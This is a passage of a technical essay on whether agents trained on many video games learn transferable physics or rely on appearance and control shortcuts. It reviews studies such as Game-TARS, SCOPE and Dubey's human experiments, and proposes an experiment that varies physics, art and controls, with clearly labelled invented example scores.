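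Under the second account the result is zero-shot, but the agent may start with the wrong buttons. If a table from another game maps "jump" to A, and A fires a gun in the new game, knowing about gravity won't get the character across a gap. Per-game tables have no entry for a new game, so the system needs a default, presumably the most common layout for that console. The score would then depend partly on how closely the new game's controls match that layout. Training on more games would give a better estimate of the most common layout, so scores could rise with the number of games even if the agent's physical knowledge didn't improve.

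A fixed table also stops the agent from learning the controls by trying out the buttons at the start of an episode.

### Two codes or twenty-seven

A router also needs codes that distinguish one action from another. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of codes, they counted a code as in main use if it received more than 0.1% of assignments. This threshold also sets a minimum for the main codes' combined share. With 512 codes and two in main use, for example, the other 510 can receive at most 0.1% each, or 51% in total, so the two main codes must receive at least 49%.

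| Codes available | In main use | Their minimum share of assignments | Match with human key presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 97% | 0.006 |
| 64 | 2 | 94% | 0.006 |
| 128 | 2 | 87% | 0.006 |
| 256 | 27 | 77% | 0.063 |
| 512 | 2 | 49% | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 5 | no minimum | 0.021 |

The match in the last column is a measure such as normalised mutual information, where 0 means no link.

If the transfer experiment used 512 codes, and they behaved as they did in this check, two codes made up at least about half of the vocabulary the agent used. A sequence of four codes has over half a million possible combinations if there are 27 codes to choose from, but only 16 if there are two. Sixteen might be enough to walk, jump and shoot. The match of 0.011 is a more serious problem, because it means we can learn almost nothing from a code about which buttons the player pressed.

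Interface aliasing would explain some of the mismatch. Within one game, though, the router has to map the code to the right button, and it couldn't do that reliably if the code were nearly uninformative. The world model would also have to predict mainly from the picture, since it would have little information about the action. It would then be hard to attribute better scores with more training games to a shared vocabulary of physical effects.

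The count of main codes may miss distinctions carried by the 510 rarer codes, which could make up as much as half of all assignments. That count also jumps from 2 to 27 and back to 2 as the total number of codes doubles, which looks more like chance in training than an effect of size. But if chance matters that much, it makes the scaling curve less reliable too, because the researchers trained a new set of codes for each point on it.

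### The same keyboard in every game

The agent in ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) plays every game by moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys, as a person would, rather than using a special action code. ByteDance trained it on more than 20,000 hours of play from about 500 games, along with images, text and recordings of other computer tasks.

This leaves interface aliasing in place, and the agent picked up strong habits of pressing certain keys. It might press the space bar to jump even when told that the up arrow was the jump key, because so many games use the space bar. It also tended to press W, the usual key for moving forward, whatever was on the screen. To break these habits, the researchers replaced keys at random in the recordings and stated the new meanings in the instructions. For example, they might replace W with X and state that X moves forward. They also rescaled mouse movements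 at random, so the agent had to judge the mouse's sensitivity from the effects of its own earlier movements.

A further habit was to repeat the last action. In over 90% of recorded steps, players did the same thing as in the step before. An agent trained in the ordinary way predicted 59% of actions correctly, but only 12% when it left out the repeats. The researchers therefore reduced the weight of repeated actions in training:

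$$\omega_t = \left(\tfrac12\right)^{k_t-1},$$

where $k_t$ is the number of steps in a row with the same action. The third identical action counts a quarter as much as the first. Overall accuracy fell to 47%, but accuracy without the repeats rose to 39%, and success in combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%. So an agent can imitate players quite accurately without having learned when to jump.

The researchers tested *Game-TARS* on four browser games it had not trained on: a race, a jumping game, an endless runner and a flying game. It scored close to or above people new to the games in most of them, and above them in the jumping and flying games. The test conditions helped it, since the researchers paused the game while it computed and compared its best result from at least five runs with the best human scores. Its instructions also explained what each key did and advised it on how to play,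 so it didn't have to discover the controls.

The researchers' evidence that more games help comes from Minecraft. The agent's success rate there rose from 42% to 65% when they added 200 billion tokens (small pieces of text or image) from other games, and to 72% when they also added general image and text data and recordings of other computer tasks. Minecraft was one of the training games, so this shows that other games can help with a familiar game, but not that skills transfer to a held-out one. The amount of data also grew along with its variety, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

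Training on other games can help an agent in a new one even if the games share no physics. The W key moves the player forward in a shooter, an underwater game and a spaceship without gravity. An agent that has learned this from a hundred games will move in the right direction in the next one, which is usually enough to beat random key presses. It may also know that the mouse turns the view and the left button fires.

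Control conventions don't settle what every key does, even within a single game. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) translates key presses into words with a table for each game. In its table for the shooter Apex Legends, W moves forward and the space bar jumps, but H triggers a "character utility action", which presumably differs between characters. The tables also list several possible meanings for ambiguous inputs, so one label can cover quite different effects on the screen.

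### Familiar actions in unfamiliar scenery

Researchers can test how much depends on appearance by changing the look of the world while keeping the actions the same. *SCOPE* (Tong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a world model for first-person shooters, games in which the player sees through the character's eyes. The model receives one picture and a series of controller movements and generates the next five seconds of video. It builds on a large pretrained video generator, which the researchers trained further on 69,000 clips from seven games.

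The researchers had an image generator draw opening scenes in four styles missing from those games, including a mythological world and a stylised open landscape. They checked whether the right thing happened in the video the model generated. Firing worked in 94% of cases, zooming in with the gunsight in 90%, and doing both together in 82%. Effects on the surroundings worked in 62%, and effects on objects in 46%. Averaged over all eight tasks, the model succeeded 71.5% of the time and the best rival 38.3%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers gave the rivals written instructions in place of the controller signals.

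They also report that video quality dropped only slightly in the new styles. One measure, similarity to a reference video, fell from 0.806 to 0.777. It is unclear what reference they used for the new scenes, since no real video exists of what happens next in a scene drawn by an image generator. This makes the similarity scores harder to interpret than the success rates.

They do show that a model can apply the effects of actions to scenery it has never seen. This is partly because the researchers deliberately kept training clips in which the action didn't suit the scene, such as firing at an empty sky. Without those clips, the model might have learned that a muzzle flash appears when an enemy is in view, rather than when the player pulls the trigger.

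However, the model mostly transferred the flash of a gun and the way the scenery slides left when the player turns right. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it handles fire, smoke and light better than objects that bend, break or react physically. So it can carry the look of an action into a new setting without much knowledge of force or contact.

It also had help with the controls. The same push on the stick turns the view by 10 degrees in Halo and 30 degrees in Call of Duty, so the researchers measured how far the picture moved in each clip and rescaled the signal:

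$$a' = a\,\frac{\bar g}{g},$$

where $a$ is the original signal, $g$ is how far the picture moves for a given push, and $\bar g$ is the average over all the clips. If a game turns twice as fast as the average, the model receives half the signal. The researchers also flipped the controls of games in which up and down were reversed. The test therefore covers new appearances but not new controls.

Adding more games didn't steadily improve the video. The model was scored on the distance between generated and real clips, where lower is better. It scored 478 with one training game, 1,018 with three and 690 with seven, even though the number of training clips rose each time. The researchers think that games with different looks gave conflicting training signals until there was enough variety. If they tested each version on its own games, the one-game model also had the easiest test.

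### What people lose when the picture changes

Dubey and colleagues measured how much human players depend on what they see, using the platform game with the key and the door described in the first section. They made many versions of it and gave each one to a different group of 120 people, who knew only that they should finish as fast as possible with the arrow keys. These are the average times and numbers of deaths:

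| Version of the game | Minutes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Window rotated, so that things fall sideways | about 3 | |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | |
| Ladders need an unusual series of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
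| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, things still fell downwards and the left arrow still moved the character left, so players could use their usual knowledge of gravity and controls. They still took eleven times as long, because they couldn't see where to stand or what to avoid. Many said they could solve the game only by memorising it.

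Sideways gravity slowed players by only about a minute. This doesn't show that gravity is unimportant, because one fall is enough to see which way things now fall, and the same rule then applies everywhere. A player who can't tell platforms from empty space, however, has to test one place after another. The delay therefore depends on how much players have to relearn as well as how useful the lost knowledge was. The rotation may also have made the controls less familiar, since pressing the up arrow would now move the character sideways on the screen.

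Players also used the pictures to decide what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Knowing what objects usually mean can also mislead people. In another small game, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

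Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent from scratch on simpler versions of the platform game. Disguising the objects, hiding them among dummies or disguising the empty space left its learning time about the same as on the unaltered game. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked alike. This agent had no expectations about keys or ladders for the disguises to upset, whereas an agent trained on hundreds of games does. The altered Atari games showed that even training on a single game can make an agent depend on the colour of a ball.

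### Current models with altered pictures and words

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) reports the closest repeat of this experiment with a pretrained model. In its method, a vision-language model picks which of an agent's past experiences are worth learning from again. The researchers changed the pictures that this model saw, for example by drawing keys as lava, but not the agent's own view or the rules of the game. The agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often. Replacing the objects with abstract patterns had a similar effect. So the pretrained model had been relying on what keys and doors normally look like, as people do, though it only selected experiences and never played the game itself.

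Tests with written games found smaller effects. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the names in games' formal rules and had language models work out the state of the game several moves ahead. Accuracy fell only a little, with random strings of letters doing the least harm and ordinary words with unrelated meanings the most. Similarly, misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks did. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), disguising tic-tac-toe and similar games also made little difference to how well models played. But the models often recognised the game from its rules, so they may have been recalling known strategies.

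*LiveCraft* (2026) tests current models in an open-world game and separates the difficulty of interpreting the screen from that of using the controls. Replacing keyboard and mouse with simpler commands helped most of the models a great deal, but only when they received a text description and didn't have to find things in a screenshot. With text, the simpler commands added 48.0 points for GPT-6 Astra, 42.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 28.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but only 0.1 for GLM-5.3 Flash. With screenshots, three models gained between 0.2 and 8.8 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 5.8.

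## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

Dubey and colleagues separately changed the physics, appearance and controls of one game, but they tested people, whose earlier experience they couldn't vary. Researchers can vary agents' experience by training them on different numbers of games, then measure how much each agent's performance drops when a new game has unfamiliar physics, appearance or controls.

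### Choosing the games

The experimenters first sort the available games into families, each containing every port, sequel and clone of a game and every other game built on the same engine. Games that share an engine often share its default gravity and friction. An agent trained on 20 of them could apply their exact fall rate to a 21st from the same engine and seem to understand falling in general. Each family therefore goes entirely into training or entirely into testing. The test uses only one game per family, so that 50 test games provide 50 separate pieces of evidence. Ideally, the test games are written for the experiment, because a vision-language model may have read about any published game.

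The next step is to separate the number of games from the amount of recorded play. Three kinds of training set are enough:

| Training set | Games | Minutes per game | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 6 | 5 |
| Long | 50 | 48 | 40 |
| Wide | 400 | 6 | 40 |

All agents train for the same number of steps. The difference between "long" and "wide" is then the effect of more games with total experience fixed, and the difference between "small" and "long" is the effect of more experience with the same games. The thousand-game study compared sets like "small" and "wide", which differ in both the number of games and the total experience.

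Five random draws of each kind of set, each with its own training run, would show how much the results depend on luck. A single set of 50 might happen to include ten games with odd gravity. Results from the large sets will seem more consistent than they should, though, because those sets share more of their games. If the pool has 800 games, two random sets of 400 share about 200, while two sets of 50 share only about three.

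The researchers then freeze each agent's weights and let it play the test games. They score its first attempt at each kind of obstacle separately, because an agent with a memory may do better on later attempts. They also let a second copy of each agent practice the test game for ten minutes, updating its weights, and then test it again. First attempts mostly reflect what the agent had already learned, and the gain from practice reflects how fast it learns.

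### Eight versions of each game

Each test game comes in eight versions, one for every combination of familiar or changed physics, appearance and controls. Researchers can make the changes as follows:

- For physics, they edit numbers such as gravity, friction or mass in the game's code.
- For appearance, they replace the pictures of objects (the *sprites*) and leave the objects' solid outlines alone.
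- For controls, they swap the buttons before a press reaches the game, which takes a few lines of code and works even for a game in an emulator.

When Blüml and colleagues altered Atari games, they could change only what the console's memory holds. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, removed this limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games in ordinary program code. Researchers can edit gravity, speeds, sprites and rewards, and combine the edits freely. For example, they can move the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the original game doesn't keep in memory. An agent can also train on 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. Kinetix, by Matthews and colleagues, is another option because it has a graphical level editor and can show the agent pictures instead of lists of objects.

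A rewritten game never matches the original exactly, and Delfosse and colleagues warn that small differences in implementation can prevent an agent trained on one from playing the other. All eight versions, including the unaltered one, should therefore run in the same program. Otherwise, a drop in performance caused by switching programs would look like an effect of the changed physics.

Every solution to a level should also depend on the changed physics, as in the Angry Birds tasks of Gamage and colleagues. Suppose the platform-game character from the earlier example, which runs at four tiles per second and jumps two tiles, or four under half gravity, faces a pit 1.5 tiles wide, then a goal platform half a tile wide, then another pit. Under normal gravity, it must take off within the last half tile before the edge. Under half gravity, it must take off between 2 and 2.5 tiles before the edge.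 No take-off point works in both versions, and both allow the same margin of an eighth of a second. A platform 1.5 tiles wide would make the altered version easier, because it would triple the margin under half gravity and leave the margin under normal gravity unchanged.

The new art should come from styles the agent has seen in training, such as racing-game art in a platform game. If the style is unfamiliar, the agent may fail simply because it can't make out the objects.

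If the buttons are swapped, an agent may never find the jump button, and then gravity can't affect its score. The researchers should therefore run the versions with swapped buttons twice, once giving the agent a list of what the buttons do and once without it. A list is better than a practice jump, which would reveal the strength of gravity as well as the right button.

Changing a number doesn't change a rule, so the experiment should also include pairs of games with different rules. Two ice-cave games might look identical, but in one the ice is slippery and in the other it crumbles underfoot. Other pairs could look nothing alike but share the same physics, such as a game with a diver and a game with an astronaut who sinks at the same slow rate. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) uses matched scenes of this kind to test video models. It changes one physical factor and checks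 whether the generated video changes where the true outcome does and stays the same everywhere else.

### What each explanation predicts

In this table, the "cost" of a change is the score in the familiar version minus the score in the changed one. All rows except the last two refer to first attempts. Each column describes an agent to which only that explanation applies.

| As the number of training games grows | Shared mechanics | Shortcuts | Faster learning |
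|---|---|---|---|
| Score with everything familiar | rises | rises | stays low |
| Cost of changed appearance | stays small | grows | stays near zero |
| Cost of changed controls, with a list of the buttons | stays small | grows | stays near zero |
| Cost of changed physics, familiar look | grows | may grow | stays near zero |
| Cost of changed physics, unfamiliar look | grows | stays near zero | stays near zero |
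| Adjustment after one jump in a game that looks familiar but has new physics | improves if gravity varied in training | doesn't improve | improves |
| Gain from ten minutes of practice | stays the same or shrinks | stays the same or shrinks | grows |

Changing the physics hurts the performance of the first kind of agent more because it has learned how fast things usually fall. When gravity is halved, it jumps from the edge of the pit and overshoots.

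A shortcut can produce the same mistake. An agent that habitually jumps just before a dark strip also takes off at the edge and overshoots, even though it has no expectations about falling. Comparing performance under usual and changed gravity in games that look unfamiliar would separate the two explanations. An agent that expects the usual fall still does better under the usual gravity, while an agent with only the habit does badly under both because it no longer sees the cue to jump.

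### An example with invented scores

The scores below are invented. They are average human-normalised scores on first attempts for agents trained on either the "long" sets of 50 games or the "wide" sets of 400. Both kinds of set contain the same amount of play. In the versions with changed controls, the agent has a list of the buttons.

| Physics | Appearance | Controls | 50 games | 400 games | Rise |
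|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Familiar | Familiar | Changed | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Familiar | Changed | Familiar | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Familiar | Changed | Changed | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Changed | Familiar | Familiar | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Changed | Familiar | Changed | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Changed | Changed | Familiar | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
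| Changed | Changed | Changed | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

To find the average cost of changed physics, $D_{\text{phys}}(N)$, subtract the average of the four versions with changed physics from the average of the four with familiar physics:

$$D_{\text{phys}}(50) = 0.23 - 0.19 = 0.04, \qquad D_{\text{phys}}(400) = 0.39 - 0.25 = 0.14 .$$

The performance drop therefore grows by 0.10, which is the *interaction* between physics and the number of games. The drop grows from 0.08 to 0.12 for appearance and from 0.06 to 0.10 for controls, so each of those interactions is 0.04.

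These numbers break down the rise of 0.20 in the fully familiar version. Half of it (0.10) depends on familiar physics, 0.04 on familiar appearance and 0.04 on familiar controls. The remaining 0.02 survives when all three change. A plain scaling curve would show only the 0.20. (The split is this neat because the invented costs simply add up, which real ones probably wouldn't.)

The result also depends on whether the drop in score is measured in absolute terms or as a share. The drop from changed appearance grows by half in absolute terms, from 0.08 to 0.12, but stays at 32% of the score with familiar appearance because that score has also risen. The drop from changed physics more than doubles as a share, from 17% to 36%. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, because that choice could determine whether reliance on appearance seems to grow.

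Averaging over familiar and unfamiliar art can also hide the most important comparison. Here, changed physics lowers the 400-game agents' score by 0.14 whether or not the art is familiar, which fits the shared-mechanics explanation. If the drop were 0.28 with familiar art and zero with unfamiliar art, the average would still be 0.14, but the agents would probably have learned timing habits tied to the art.

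### How precise the result would be

Suppose the cost of changed physics, measured separately in each game, has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 50 test games. The 95% interval for its average is then

$$\pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{50}} \approx \pm 0.08 .$$

That is enough to distinguish a drop of 0.14 from zero, but not a drop of 0.04. Narrowing the interval to ±0.04 would take about 216 games.

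The interactions are harder to measure because training runs differ even when the number of games is the same. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the average cost between training runs, and let there be $R$ runs at each number of games. If the change in cost from 50 to 400 training games also has a standard deviation of 0.3 across test games, its interval is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{50} + \frac{2s^2}{R}} .$$

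With $s = 0.05$, the interval is ±0.16 with one run at each size and ±0.10 with five. Even with five runs, the largest interaction in the example, 0.10, would be only just distinguishable from zero, and the two interactions of 0.04 could not be detected. Adding test games can't make up for having only one run at each size, because the interval would still be ±0.14 with an unlimited number of games.

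With five draws of each of the three kinds of training set, the experiment needs 15 trained agents. If each agent plays 400 versions for ten episodes each, the 15 agents play 60,000 episodes in total.

### Checking the predictions as well as the scores

Scores mix an agent's expectations with its aim, its timing and its choice of goal. If the agent has a world model, researchers can test the expectations directly by measuring its prediction error in the parts of the picture that really changed. To see whether the error is small, they compare it with the error from copying the last frame:

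$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{copy}}} .$$

Copying scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. If copying gives an error of 0.20 and the model an error of 0.05, the skill is 0.75. If each mechanic is scored separately, as in the work of Onoda and colleagues, the region could be just what falling changed. Researchers should report errors in the unchanged parts separately, because predicting movement where there was none doesn't lower the skill score.

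Prediction errors can also show what a model is sensitive to. In *LeWorldModel*, a 2026 paper on a world model that learns from pixels, the error rose significantly when an object teleported, but not reliably when it changed colour. Repeating this comparison with models trained on each number of games would show whether more games make a model more sensitive to impossible motion, to unfamiliar colours or to both.

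### What a probe can and can't show

A *probe* is a small regression trained to predict a known quantity, such as a ball's speed, from the numbers inside a frozen network. Its accuracy, $R^2$, is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on Atari games. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85 in one model and 0.81 in the other, and the paddle's position almost perfectly. But a probe on the raw pixels recovered the paddle's position just as well, so the paddle result is weak evidence about what the models learned. The ball result is better evidence because the pixel probe failed on the ball. Another useful check, from *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), is to train a control probe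 on shuffled answers, which have no real connection to its inputs.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. For example, two consecutive frames are enough to calculate a ball's speed. If a network passes both frames through its layers, a probe can calculate the speed even if the network never does.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can encode a physical property and still predict its effects wrongly. In the paper's simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. One world model was given extra training targets that made these properties easier to read out. A probe could then recover the drag on a gliding object almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. Drag was harder to read out from another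 model, but that model correctly predicted shorter glides for objects with more drag, with the distance falling at 1.04 times the true rate.

That last measure would work well for games. Researchers could build games that look alike but differ in gravity, let the agent watch an object fall once in each, and divide the change in its next prediction from game to game by the change in the true outcome. A ratio of 1 would mean that the prediction changes with gravity as much as it should, and 0 that it does not change with gravity at all.

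### Changing a quantity inside the network

Researchers can test whether a network uses a quantity by changing the numbers that represent it and checking whether the predictions change in the right way. Zhang pushed one model's internal state along the directions the probes had found, and larger pushes changed the predictions more. But Zhang measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. Large pushes in random directions might also have changed the predictions, and the paper reports no test of this.

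Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter test. They trained a world model on two discs that move and collide in a box. The model keeps its information about the scene in 192 numbers, the hidden state $z$. The test changes the velocity of one disc inside the model:

1. For 1,024 training scenes, the researchers compare the hidden state in the original scene with the hidden state after one disc's velocity has changed in one direction.
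2. They find the four directions, $U_4$, that capture most of these differences.
3. They fit a simple formula that turns the current scene and the desired change in velocity into four coefficients, $c$.
4. In a new scene, they add the change once:

$$z^* = z + U_4\,c .$$

5. The model then predicts 12 further steps without any new observations or corrections.

If the edit works, the disc should follow the path it would have taken at the new velocity, including any collisions. Liu and Chen repeated the procedure on three newly trained models, with all settings fixed in advance. In scenes without collisions, 87%, 100% and 71% of the edits met their criteria. In scenes with collisions, the figures were 91%, 92% and 97%. They required at least 80% in both kinds of scene, so two of the three models passed. Random changes of the same size failed in all three, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or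 the wrong moment didn't produce the intended effect either.

This is good evidence that these models used their representation of velocity to predict motion. The approach did not work for position, because edits to a disc's position failed the checks that their effect was specific to the intended change. The models also had an easier task than a game-playing agent, because they received the discs' positions and velocities as numbers instead of pictures, and their training included examples with altered velocities.

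A failed edit proves less than a successful one, because a network may represent a quantity along many directions. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) could easily read an object's direction of motion from the video network V-JEPA 2, but editing it along a single probe direction left the result more than 80 degrees off target. When they used all the probe directions they had found, the error fell below half a degree. They measured this error with a probe, so the result shows that they changed the representation, not that the network's predictions changed to match.

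*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) checks the generated motion itself. It takes videos in which a ball would roll left and pushes the video model's internal state towards "right". As a control, it pushes the state towards "left", which shouldn't reverse the ball's direction. The push towards "right" reversed the ball far more often than the control, and more often than asking for rightward motion in the text prompt.

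The platform game with the narrow goal offers a similar test for gravity. Researchers would find the directions that represent gravity in the training games, then shift the agent's state towards half gravity in a held-out game with normal gravity. If the agent uses that representation, it should jump far too early, 2 to 2.5 tiles before the edge, and land on the near side of the pit instead of reaching the goal. A shift of the same size in a random direction shouldn't have this effect. Success would show that the agent shares a representation of gravity between games and that this representation affects its jumps. The test requires an agent with some form of memory.

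### When the altered game is harder for everyone

An agent may score lower in a changed version because that version is harder. Delfosse and colleagues caution that a modification can change a game's difficulty, its goal or the best way to play it, and Blüml and colleagues note that altered Atari games have no standard scale of difficulty. Several changes together can make a game nearly unplayable. Dubey and colleagues built a version of their platform game with hidden objects, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard even though they had played hundreds of rounds of an earlier version. If every agent scores near zero in such a version, we can't tell from the scores what any of them learned.

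Human players can show whether a version is playable, but they aren't neutral judges of difficulty. They expect things to fall at a familiar rate and the left key to move left, so a change may slow them down for the same reason it slows the agent.

Agents that start from random weights don't have these expectations. Researchers can train one on each version for the same number of steps and compare the final scores. Dubey and colleagues did this for changes in appearance but not for changes in physics or controls, where they thought it unnecessary because the picture stayed the same. But the wider goal platform in the earlier example makes the game easier under half gravity without any change to the art, so changes in physics need this comparison too.

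A more direct solution is to swap which physics is familiar. Researchers would generate two collections of training games that are identical except that one has normal gravity and the other half gravity. They would train agents on each and test all of them under both. Suppose the agents used to normal gravity lose 0.14 when gravity is halved, and those used to half gravity lose 0.04 when it returns to normal. If $f$ is the advantage of familiar gravity and $h$ is the extra difficulty of half gravity, then

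$$f + h = 0.14, \qquad f - h = 0.04,$$

so $f = 0.09$ and $h = 0.05$. Without the swap, the researchers would have overestimated the effect of familiar gravity by more than half.
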